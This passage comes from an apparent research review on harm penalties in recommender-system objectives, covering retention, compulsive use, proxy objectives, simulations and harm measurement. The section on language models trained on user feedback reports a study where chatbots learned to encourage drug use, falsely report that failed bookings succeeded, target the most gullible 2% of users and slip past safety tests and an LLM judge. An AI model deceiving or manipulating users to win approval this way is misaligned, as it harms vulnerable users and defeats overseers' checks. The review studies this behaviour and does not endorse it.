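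Theorem 1 covers the case in which h is zero for every item. In an example with q = 0.1, two candidates compete for a single slot. The first has p = 0.8 and h = 0.3, and the second has p = 0.7 and h = 0. Leaving out λq, which is the same for both, they score 0.8(1 − 0.2λ) and 0.7(1 + 0.1λ), so the second ranks first when λ exceeds about 0.43. With a perfect filter, h would be zero for both, and the first candidate would rank first at every λ.

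The penalty lowers the value of a click when h is greater than q, the risk when the user chooses for herself, and raises it when h is less than q. If every candidate had h = 0.15 and q were 0.1, the penalty would make each click worth less, and above λ = 20 a click would count as a loss. The platform would then do best by showing whatever the user was least likely to accept. If her own choices were completely safe, q would be zero and the penalty would be λ times the probability that she clicks and comes to harm, as in the earlier example with items A, B and C.

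The theorem is less sensitive to what the user does after rejecting the feed. If she goes to bed instead of searching the internet, q is lower but the best policy stays the same. The theorem does require that q not depend on which items she has just seen. A harmless video about a crash diet might send her looking for something more extreme the same evening. Then q differs between items, and λ affects the best policy immediately rather than after months of drift.

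The model also counts every click as a gain. If the harm comes from watching too much, a higher p means more harm, and a penalty conflicts with the click term even when each item is harmless on its own.

### Whether retention already penalises harm

A platform that optimises for retention might avoid harm without a harm term. People who feel worse after using a feed may stop using it, in which case harmful recommendations would lower retention. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) treats the retention signal as an overall estimate of the user's satisfaction at the end of a session. Its method assigns credit for a return visit to the items recommended in the session before it.

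The argument can be put as a formula. If the chance that a user stays is a × engagement − b × harm, plus a constant, then dividing by a shows that a system maximising retention ranks items by

engagement − (b/a) × harm

It acts as if its harm weight were λ = b/a. In the earlier example, item A had a click probability of 0.30 and a harm probability of 0.20, and item B had 0.25 and 0.02. With a = 0.5, the contributions to retention are as follows.

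| b | Implied λ | Item A | Item B | Item chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.170 | 0.127 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.125 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.130 | 0.123 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.110 | 0.121 | B |

At b = 0.1, harm drives some users away, but too few to change the system's choice. The system switches to B only when b exceeds about 0.14. The designer does not set b, because it depends on how users react to harm. If the platform adds an explicit penalty, so that it maximises retention minus μ times harm, the effective weight on harm becomes (b + μ)/a.

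Some models make b clearly positive. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a user comes back more often when what she sees is useful enough to outweigh her natural loss of interest, and less often when it is not. If the recommendations regularly fall short, she leaves for good. Long use also depletes her interest, so a platform that aims for long-term engagement has its own reason to suggest a break.

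*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) shows, in a model, that ranking by engagement can lose a lot of utility, but that a platform that values the future almost as much as the present can get close to the best possible level of both engagement and utility. The platform does this without measuring utility, by recommending items that a few people might love alongside popular ones and learning from what each user chooses.

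The threat of leaving protects users much less in *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), which models content creators as well as users. When all users are alike and the system ranks by engagement, creators add attention-grabbing tricks until the platform is worth nothing to users, and stop there because any more would drive them away. If content without tricks has positive value, random recommendations would leave users strictly better off. With two types of user, either engagement ranking or random recommendations can be better for users.

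Users' ability to punish a platform also depends on whether they have an alternative. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models two platforms that each choose how much harmful but engaging content to show before users choose which to join. In this model, campaigns that raise awareness of harmful content can benefit all users, but they may also increase the dominant platform's market share. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022) raises the possibility that a recommender would serve people well while trying to win them over and exploit them once it was dominant, which in the terms used here means that b would shrink as the platform grew.

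The second paper also illustrates a harm that gives users little reason to leave. In its toy society, people either cooperate with one another or do not, and recommenders that maximise engagement leave few cooperators in nearly every setting. If harm falls on society at large, or on a stranger who is harassed, b can be zero for the person using the feed. It can also be zero when the user is harmed but blames something else, such as when she loses sleep and blames her job.

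When harm consists of compulsive use, b may be negative because what hurts the user also brings her back, and a retention objective then rewards harm. If b were −0.1 in the example, the system would choose B only if μ exceeded about 0.24, compared with 0.14 if b were zero.

*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows when a platform would profit from content that lowers a user's welfare but makes her spend longer on the platform. A platform funded by advertising can gain by showing such content because it earns money from the time she spends there, whereas one that charges a subscription cannot, because the content lowers what she is willing to pay. An online appendix covers the case where each user's benefit depends on how much everyone else uses the platform. The advertising platform's incentives stay the same in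 that case, but the result for subscriptions changes.

The sign of b must be determined by experiment, and it may vary by type of harm because different harms affect use differently. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* reports a field experiment in which hiding toxic content reduced the time people spent. This suggests that b can be negative for toxicity, although time spent is not the same as retention.

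### Users who stay longer than they want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) assume that people sometimes do things that are not good for them, such as using a feed compulsively, so long sessions do not necessarily mean satisfied users. They compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has eaten nearly all the chips may not want the host to refill the bowl, even though her behaviour suggests that she does. The paper also assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading their behaviour.

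The paper models a user with two parts. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability m, which represents what the paper calls the content's moreishness. If system 1 wants another, the user continues without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue.

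System 2 gets an average value v from each item for as long as it is interested. After each item it remains interested with probability r. Meanwhile the user gives up W per item, the value of whatever else she could be doing. (The paper writes p and q for m and r.)

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − r) items on average, she gains v − W per item. In the second she no longer wants to be there, but system 1 keeps her for another m/(1 − m) items on average, and each of these costs her W. Her expected utility U and session length T are

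U = (v − W)/(1 − r) − mW/(1 − m)

T = 1/(1 − r) + m/(1 − m)

System 2 anticipates all this and does not open the app if U is negative. The table below uses v = 3 and r = 0.5. The third column is for a user with W = 1, and the last two are for a population whose W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5.

| m | Items per session | Utility when W = 1 | Share who open the app | Items per person, including non-users |
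|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 3 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 0.67 | 4.0 | 2 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 1 | 70% | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 0 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 0.85 | 7.7 | stays away | 28% | 2.2 |

For the user with W = 1, engagement peaks at m = 0.8, where the platform is worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when the platform can vary only m. Just beyond that point she quits, so the platform would see her sessions get steadily longer until she suddenly went "cold turkey".

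The platform cannot tell from session length alone whether the user's utility has risen or fallen. If m rises from 0 to 0.5, sessions grow from two items to three and her utility falls from 4 to 3. If r instead rises from 0.5 to 0.67 while m stays at 0, sessions grow by the same amount but her utility rises from 4 to 6. A browser extension that re-ranked the feed for her benefit would have the same problem if it could observe only her behaviour.

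The platform might know which items were unwanted and subtract λ for each. Its objective would then be

T − λm/(1 − m) = 1/(1 − r) + (1 − λ)m/(1 − m)

If the system can vary only moreishness, raising λ from zero doesn't change the best policy until λ reaches 1. Below 1, the best policy keeps m as high as she will tolerate, and above 1 it sets m = 0.

Moreish content can also be better. If raising m by 0.1 also raises v by 0.1, starting from v = 3, her utility is highest at an m of about 0.29. Engagement is highest at an m of about 0.85, where her utility is again zero. Removing everything that appeals to impulse would therefore also keep her utility below its maximum.

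Retention helps only partly in this model. Everyone in the table's population opens the app until m passes 0.67, so an objective that only counted users would score m = 0.67 and m = 0 the same. Over this range b is zero. A platform that maximised total items across the whole population would choose m = 0.67, where average utility is 2, compared with 4 at m = 0. It would at least avoid m = 0.8, where sessions are longer but half the users are lost. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend looking at how many people use the platform as well as how long they stay. Longer sessions with fewer users suggest that the content is moreish and of little value.

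Two theorems in the paper describe when engagement is a poor guide to utility. If the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises utility, the engagement-maximising content either is more moreish or keeps people interested for longer while giving them less value per item. The second case can occur without any lack of self-control, as when a long series of instructional videos holds someone's attention although one short video would have solved their problem. Conversely, if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

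A platform can find out which situation it is in by asking users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. As sessions get longer, average satisfaction eventually falls if m is larger than r and eventually rises if r is larger than m. The platform can also ask users how much of their time on the app they regret, but it should not simply minimise that amount, because it is zero for someone who never opens the app.

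Inserting breaks is another way to test whether people are staying against their own wishes. The model treats a break as an item with no pull and no value that leaves the user's interest intact. When m = 0.8 and W = 1, making one item in ten a break cuts the session from 6 items to about 4.8 and raises the user's utility from 0 to about 1.2. When m = 0, the same change barely affects the session and lowers her utility by about 0.2. A large drop in use after breaks are introduced is therefore a sign that people had been staying when they didn't want to.

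These results assume that users correctly predict how a session will affect them. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay may keep opening an app even when her utility from it is below zero. The basic model also leaves out habit formation, so a year of moreish videos does not make the user more impulsive. Allowing for either mistaken predictions or habit formation would make retention a weaker safeguard than the table suggests.

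### Harms the objective leaves out

A platform rarely measures every harm. It might penalise toxicity and reports but not measure lost sleep or damage to public debate. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a system optimises for only some of the things people value.

The model represents the world as a list of attributes, such as wellbeing or variety, and people are better off with more of each. A limited resource prevents all the attributes from being high at once. The system maximises a proxy objective that depends on only some of them. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score better.

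Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The table shows the result of fully optimising different objectives, with no attribute allowed below zero.

| Objective | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Total utility |
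|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Revenue + quality | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Revenue + quality + wellbeing | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| Revenue + quality + 10 × wellbeing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 9.9 | 11.9 |

Including wellbeing in the objective works like a harm term that covers damage to the community but not the loss of diversity. It recovers a little over half of the lost utility, but diversity still falls to zero whatever the weight on wellbeing. If the weight exceeds 4, total utility is lower than with no harm term. So a partial harm term can be well worth having, but raising its weight does not make up for the harms it leaves out.

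The loss in this example is limited because diversity cannot fall below zero. The paper's main theorem gives two conditions for an unlimited loss. Pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns can produce the first condition, because each further gain in engagement then adds less utility while further losses of something else reduce it more. Under these conditions, optimising the proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

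Several of these assumptions do not hold for a real feed. The theorem takes the optimisation to its limit, whereas a ranking system can only pick from existing posts and may stop well short of that limit. The theorem also assumes that giving up some of any attribute always makes room for more of the others, but removing some harms, such as broken links or duplicate posts, may improve the feed without reducing engagement. Finally, it assumes that the objective never changes, while platforms revise theirs.

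Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing the omitted attributes at all. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. A platform can do this for the harms it measures by setting numeric limits on how far other metrics may worsen, but holding a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant is much harder.

The other remedy is to keep changing the objective so that it always contains the attributes for which a small improvement is worth most relative to the resource it uses. In the example, a platform that began with revenue and quality at 3 and diversity and wellbeing at 6 would be right to optimise revenue and quality at first, because total utility would rise from 18 towards 20. If the platform never switched objectives, total utility would end at 14.1.

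This procedure guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to revise the objective in time. They must also know how much each attribute currently matters, including attributes the objective leaves out. Designers often leave out a harm because they cannot measure it, and then they may not know when to add it.

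## Simulations: policies trained with and without a harm term

Simulations avoid the problem of unmeasured harm. The designer decides what simulated users like, how they respond to items and what harms them, so the program can count every harm. The designer can also test two recommenders with different objectives on identical simulated users, which a platform cannot do with real people.

Some studies add a harm term to the objective, derive a new policy, and compare it with one derived without the term. This comparison provides direct evidence about whether a harm term changes what a system learns. Other studies only re-rank the recommender's finished list. They can measure how much harmful material the new order keeps off the screen, but they provide no evidence about learning because the model stays the same.

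### Films and drifting tastes

Chee and colleagues tested their theory of drifting tastes on film data in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*. They used ratings from MovieLens, a public collection, to build a separate test for each of five genres, with the 100 most-rated films and 100 users. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" in any of five categories, including violence, profanity and frightening scenes. As in the theory, the platform recommended only harmless items, in this case one film at a time. The harm weight λ was 100.

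The new policy accounts for where a user's tastes will settle. The test compares it with alternating optimisation, a static policy based on the user's original tastes, and random choice. Theorem 1 implies that λ does not affect the alternating and static policies, so they behave as if the objective had no harm term. Each cell below gives the probabilities of a click and of harm, in that order, once tastes have settled.

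| Genre | Anticipates drift | Alternating | Static | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.810 / 0.055 | 0.774 / 0.070 | 0.778 / 0.071 | 0.487 / 0.162 |
| Adventure | 0.676 / 0.041 | 0.666 / 0.045 | 0.645 / 0.048 | 0.303 / 0.095 |
| Comedy | 0.717 / 0.045 | 0.684 / 0.054 | 0.645 / 0.062 | 0.306 / 0.116 |
| Fantasy | 0.649 / 0.034 | 0.662 / 0.034 | 0.603 / 0.040 | 0.223 / 0.082 |
| Sci-Fi | 0.812 / 0.037 | 0.742 / 0.055 | 0.749 / 0.054 | 0.385 / 0.129 |

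For Action films, the policy that anticipates drift got more clicks than the static policy and led to about a fifth less harm. For Fantasy films, alternating optimisation got more clicks than the policy that anticipates drift, and the two policies' overall scores were almost identical, at −2.754 and −2.760. This contradicts Chee and colleagues' statement that the new policy beat its competitors on both measures in every genre. The paper's headline improvement of 77% is over random choice in Sci-Fi. The improvement over alternating optimisation in that genre is 39%.

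Much of the reduction in harm came from users accepting more recommendations. Dividing the probability of harm by the probability of rejection gives a rough figure for how often users' own choices were harmful. For Action, this figure was 32% under the static policy and 29% under the new one. If it had stayed at 32%, the higher acceptance rate alone would have cut the probability of harm from 0.071 to about 0.061. On this estimate, nearly two-thirds of the reduction came from higher acceptance, and the rest came from steering users' tastes away from harmful films.

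The table doesn't include a policy that anticipated drift but gave harm no weight, and such a policy might have achieved part of this too. The test is therefore clearer evidence for taking drift into account than for the harm term. Chee and colleagues did find that the new policy's lead grew as λ rose, but this was partly because a higher λ magnifies any difference in harm. The lead shrank when users' tastes returned more strongly to their starting point, because every policy then had less influence on those tastes.

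### Penalising changes in taste

The film policy's designers derived it from equations they already had. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning has no such equations, and it may learn that changing its users increases its reward. Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a feed of political content and found that a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise its users to raise long-term engagement.

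*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a penalty could prevent this kind of learning. The simulation represents each user's tastes as a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. At each step the user picks an item from a selection, usually one close to her tastes. Her tastes then move towards what she expects the feed to offer, though she also gives weight to what she likes now. By design, users are more predictable when their tastes are in two regions, around 80° and 270°. Predictable users bring more engagement, so the recommender can increase engagement by pushing users' tastes towards those regions.

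The harm term scores each item the user picks by how well it suits the tastes she started with and the tastes she would have developed if the recommender had chosen at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The training objective adds these two scores to ordinary engagement, with equal weight on all three. If a recommender raises engagement by changing what the user likes, the other two scores fall.

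Carroll and colleagues trained two kinds of policy with and without the extra terms: a reinforcement learning policy, which plans ahead, and a short-sighted policy, which considers only the next choice. The table gives the total value over a simulated user's history, averaged over 1,000 histories.

| Items valued by | Short-sighted, engagement only | Planning ahead, engagement only | Short-sighted, penalised | Planning ahead, penalised |
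|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The policy that planned ahead for engagement alone got the most engagement, but the items users picked had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. With the penalty, the same learning method produced a policy that kept users much closer to those tastes, so here the harm term clearly changed what the system learned. It also reduced engagement by 30%, which the paper describes as a slight reduction.

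The penalised policy was trained to maximise the sum, which makes the sum's rise from 6.33 to 16.05 less impressive. The short-sighted policy gained engagement when the penalty was added, but Carroll and colleagues call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary because the policy does not plan for the total. They also acknowledge that the penalty is conservative. If a feed led someone to love chamber music, the penalty would count that against the feed unless random recommendations would have done the same.

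### Harm to others, and compulsive use

The film and shifting-taste examples concern only the person using the feed. In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Francisco Carvalho simulates harm that spreads through a society. The simulated users are nodes in a network and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Users tend to copy neighbours who do better. A user linked to a defector may try to replace that link, and the recommender suggests the new neighbour.

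Engagement is the number of links replaced. Carvalho first tried fixed rules. Always suggesting defectors produced the highest rate of replacement, and always suggesting cooperators produced the lowest, because users with cooperative neighbours have no reason to ask for new ones. Matching cooperators with cooperators and defectors with defectors spread cooperation less than random suggestions did. Carvalho suspects that this rule cut defectors off from anyone who might have changed them, though he did not test this.

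Carvalho's engagement maximisers generally left society worse off. He also trained policies to maximise the final number of cooperators. When several recommenders competed, society generally did better with these policies than with engagement maximisers or no recommender. The experiment replaces the whole objective instead of adding a penalty, so it does not show how large a harm weight would need to be. Users in the model cannot leave, so it also does not test whether the threat of losing users would restrain a recommender, although Carvalho presents it as a test of retention as a reward.

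*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates habitual overuse. The simulated user has a planning system and a habit system, much like the two-part user of Kleinberg and colleagues, except that habits form through use. A brief visit to the feed has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, and prolonged use leads to harmful aftereffects. The relative weight of planning and habit varies from user to user.

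Their recommender has two modules with opposite rewards. The engagement module earns 1 point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses 1 when she rejects it. The other module earns 1 when she avoids content and loses 1 when she stays too long. The researchers compared this design with one in which both modules pursue engagement. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

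Under the engagement-only design, most users who were offered mainly addictive content became addicted, while those offered mainly non-addictive content gradually left the platform. Opposing modules reduced addiction, but over time many users stopped using the platform. Use was steadier when the engagement module learned more slowly, and balanced use was most stable when each module also learned from the other's feedback. The harm reward was defined the same way throughout, so whether users ended up with balanced habits or left for good depended partly on how the system learned.

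Livella and colleagues conclude that their final design reduces addiction without sacrificing engagement. They give no figures for either effect, and acknowledge that some addiction persisted under difficult conditions. A real recommender would also have to detect overuse before responding to it. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025), an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, examines how well overuse can be predicted from measures available to a recommender. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible* (2025) proposes a reward that balances engagement against long-term wellbeing, but leaves simulations to later work.

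### Language models trained on user feedback

The simulated recommenders above had few options. Carroll and colleagues' policies, for instance, chose among six kinds of selection. A language model can write almost anything, so it has many more ways to satisfy an objective. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. The chatbots' incentive resembles a recommender's, since both are rewarded for how users react.

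The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the new version then talked to more users. In one setting, users discussed personal problems in a therapy-like conversation. In another, they asked the chatbot to book travel, but the booking tool failed and the users did not see the failure. The remaining settings involved advice about risky behaviour and questions about politics.

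Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds when it could win over every user. The chatbot encouraged users to take drugs if that was what they wanted to hear, and it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The same pattern appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, most users rewarded good advice, and only 2% could be won over by encouragement to do something harmful. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information, even when that information did not describe them as gullible, and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Training favoured this targeting because treating both groups alike would have earned less approval.

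This would be hard to see in the overall harm rate, which would be only about 2% even if every conversation with these users went badly. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to tell people what they want to hear) showed no difference between this model and the original. For recommenders, *Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone* (Singh and colleagues, 2020) addressed the most exposed users. Chee and colleagues describe its method as reinforcement learning that balances an engagement reward with a measure of harm, "health risk".

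Williams and colleagues tried two ways of making the training safer. They first mixed in examples of good and bad replies from existing safety datasets. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a company relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

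The other approach was to have a second language model judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. In one version, the rejected conversations stayed in as examples of what to avoid, which is closer to a harm penalty. Judges often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

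In the therapy and political conversations, the judge could recognise harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them from borderline examples that passed. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the subtler manipulation. Both failures fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about incomplete objectives, because training pushed the chatbot towards whatever the judge did not count as harmful.

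All the users in these experiments were simulated. Williams and colleagues cite a study with human participants, published at about the same time by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can teach language models to convince people that wrong answers are right. This supports the general mechanism in a less dangerous setting, but it does not show how many real users a chatbot could exploit as it did the simulated 2%.

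### Re-ranking a finished list

RankAid, the re-ranking layer in *First, do no harm*, is meant for users at risk of suicide. Its designers tested it on a MovieLens dataset of about 3,900 films. A language model, instructed to act as a psychologist, read each film's synopsis and gave it a risk score and a "therapeutic rescue" score, both from 0 to 1. It labelled 18% of the films harmful and 48% therapeutic. RankAid's score for a film is

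affinity − 0.2 × vulnerability × risk + 0.2 × vulnerability × rescue

with a minimum of zero. Affinity is the original model's prediction, and vulnerability runs from 0 for a stable user to 1 for someone in extreme crisis. *Copycat*, a film with a risk of 0.70 and a rescue score of 0.30, loses 0.08 at maximum vulnerability. *Toy Story*, with scores of 0.05 and 0.85, gains 0.16. *Copycat* then stays ahead only if its original affinity was more than 0.24 higher.

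| Vulnerability | Harmful films in the top ten | Therapeutic films in the top ten | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
| 0.56 | 0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

Ranking accuracy here measures how well the list places the user's highly rated films near the top. It falls by about a third between the first row and the last, which the designers call slight and acceptable. Harmful films are already gone at a vulnerability of 0.56, so the only gain from the further loss of accuracy is a few more therapeutic films.

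The harmful films disappear largely because of the formula itself. The language model based its "harmful" label on the same risk and rescue scores that the formula uses, so the test mostly confirms that lowering the scores of risky films lowers their rank. The designers also set each user's vulnerability themselves, assuming that another system would detect it. If that system missed someone in crisis and gave her a vulnerability of 0, RankAid would show her the original list. The simulated users never feel better or worse after watching a film, so the simulation cannot test the claim that RankAid helps to calm a crisis.

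In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) replayed the real YouTube histories of 128 American adults through automated accounts and recorded the 30 videos YouTube suggested after each history. Three language models then re-ranked the suggestions. With one prompt, the models matched videos to the user's history. With another, they also had to broaden the range of topics and viewpoints and to demote conspiratorial or extreme political content.

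The table gives the probability that a problematic video ranked above a non-problematic one in sessions with a right-leaning viewing history. A probability of 0.5 means the ranking neither promoted nor demoted problematic videos. YouTube's own ranking scored 0.48.

| Model | Personalisation only | With demotion and diversity instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |
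| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Two of the three models promoted problematic videos when asked only to personalise, and all three demoted them when told to. The added instructions also removed most of the models' gains in relevance, measured by how well the lists matched what users went on to watch, but the lists were still at least as relevant as YouTube's order. Because the second prompt also asked for diversity, the harm instruction may not account for the whole change. An instruction also has no adjustable λ, and the same wording had quite different effects on different models.

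Ghasemian and colleagues used a language model to label problematic videos. When they checked it against human labels, it found 88% of the problematic videos, but 38% of the videos it flagged were not problematic according to the human labels. The human annotators agreed only moderately before a third person settled their differences. The effect on videos that people would consider extreme may therefore differ from the figures above.

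The users in this study never saw the new rankings. Their histories show what they watched from YouTube's lists, but not how they would have reacted to a list that put conspiracy videos last. They might have watched something else, searched for the conspiracy videos or closed the site. Re-ordering old lists also cannot show how YouTube's predictions would change after retraining on those reactions.

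### When the designer writes both the user and the harm

A simulation can show that a harm term changes a policy under certain assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold for real users. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting in which manipulation would benefit the recommender, and they note that not every real setting will be like this. In the film test, the starting tastes come from real ratings, but Chee and colleagues chose how quickly those tastes change, and the harm term would have had no effect if they had stayed fixed. Their dataset does not show how users would have reacted to films they never saw.

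Simulations usually use the same definition of harm in both the objective and the evaluation, so if the definition is wrong, a policy can score better while real harm stays the same or increases. The film test, for example, counts a film with severe profanity as harmful whether or not it hurts anyone. The weights are also hard to apply to other kinds of harm, since a λ of 100 for viewings of "Severe" films has no obvious equivalent for lost sleep or harassment.

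One way to rely less on the designer is to learn the simulated user from data. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of the user on 7,500 recorded histories of their original simulated users. The training data included only the selections offered and the items chosen, as a platform's data would. They then trained new recommenders on this learned user and tested them on the original one. The penalised policy scored 15.52 on the sum of the three measures, close to the 16.05 scored by a policy trained directly on the original user. The policy trained for engagement alone scored 3.36.

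Estimates from the learned user put the harmful policy's score at 7.17, more than twice the true value, and the penalised policy's at 15.15, which was nearly right. A platform relying on these estimates would have picked the better policy but underestimated how bad the other was for users. The researchers could detect the error only because they had written the original users and knew their tastes. With real people, a platform can check predicted choices against actual ones, but it has no record of their underlying preferences to compare with the model's estimates.

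## Surveys, user reports and classifiers as measures of harm

A platform has to infer harm from what it can record about real people, whereas the designer of a simulation decides what harms the simulated users. The platform can analyse a post, log what the viewer does with it, or ask the viewer about the post, their past week or their life in general. Measures that are closer to what people mean by harm tend to yield less data and make it harder to trace the harm to particular posts.

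### Classifiers and raters

A content classifier is a model that takes a post's text, sound or images and returns a number, usually the estimated probability that the post contains something like nudity, harassment or spam. To build one, a company pays people to label a sample of posts under written guidelines, then trains the model to reproduce their labels. The classifier can score every new post before anyone sees it, which makes it the easiest harm proxy to put in a value function.

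Other quality scores are based on a post's origin or audience. Cunningham and colleagues list several that Facebook has used, including how much traffic a website gets from search engines and how central it is in the network of links between sites. In 2020 an internal Facebook study found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those popular with only one side.

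When a harm is rare, most of the posts a classifier flags can be harmless. Suppose one post in a thousand contains harassment, and a classifier flags 90% of those posts and 1% of the rest. Out of a million posts, it flags 900 that contain harassment and 9,990 that don't, so only about 8% of the flagged posts contain harassment. A filter that removed every flagged post would remove about eleven harmless posts for every harmful one. A penalty based on accurate probabilities works better, because it counts a flagged post as 0.08 of a harmful event instead of a whole one.

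A classifier that perfectly reproduced its raters' labels would still miss some harm. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms and users define harassment differently, and that its effect depends on things outside the post, such as the viewer's relationship with the sender or existing stress. For example, "See you after school" can be friendly from one classmate and a threat from another.

In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, a survey with more than 5,000 respondents, 53% said the effect of seeing or sharing such content depended on how they felt at the time, 35% said it made their mood worse, and 1.5% said it improved their mood. A classifier that uses only the post gives it the same score whatever the viewer's mood. The survey also found that 83% had viewed self-harm content they had not searched for, so a system that decides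 what to show can affect at least some of the harm.

### Reports, blocks and "see less"

When a user reports a post, blocks an account or taps "see less", the platform records who did it, to which item and when. Engineers can train a model on these records, as they would on likes, to predict the probability that a given viewer will object to a given post. Unlike a classifier's score, this prediction can differ between viewers of the same post. Negative feedback can also conflict with engagement. Meta found that some users liked a post and then asked to see fewer similar posts.

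Most people never use these controls. At most of the platforms in the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, fewer than 10% of users used any control other than following accounts. A 2022 analysis at Facebook found about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones.

How often people use a control also depends on its design. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default. One platform at the workshop had raised the use of controls as much as tenfold, and platforms had tried methods such as prompting people and putting a control on every post. If reports double after a company makes its report button more prominent, users may be no worse off than before.

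A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a post did no harm. The Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity, surveyed 9,988 teenagers in England and Wales in 2026. Among those who had seen influencers discussing masculinity or women's supposed inferiority, 70% said they had kept scrolling, 18% had blocked or reported what they saw, and 11% had commented to object, according to UKNIP's *Two-thirds of teenagers saw misogynistic content online, survey finds*. In a log, scrolling past such a video looks much like scrolling past a dull one. A value function that rewards comments would count the objections in the post's favour.

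User reports are rare but informative. Cunningham and colleagues found that negative controls often correlate strongly with quality scores and survey answers, and can predict both as accurately as likes and comments can. But the people who use these controls are not a random sample, and some report posts to suppress an opponent.

### Asking about a single post

An item-level survey avoids that selection because the platform chooses whom to ask. The platform shows a question under a small random share of posts, such as whether the post was worth the user's time or good or bad for the world. People can still decline to answer, but the least active users and those who would never report a post can also be asked.

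The platform then has to extend a small number of answers to every user and every post. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes one model that does this for short videos. Meta asks users "How well does this video match your interests?" and they answer on a five-point scale, as PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) explains. Because answers are extremely sparse, the model is given predictions Meta already makes about other events, and it learns how these relate to survey answers. This takes far fewer answers than learning people's tastes from scratch. But to the extent that the model relies on those predictions, it will also miss anything they fail to capture.

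Social Media Today reports that before Meta used these surveys, its recommendations matched users' true interests only 48.3% of the time by the company's own measure. That shows how much what people engage with can differ from what they say they want. But the survey question measures interest rather than harm, and a video promoting starvation diets could match a viewer's interests perfectly.

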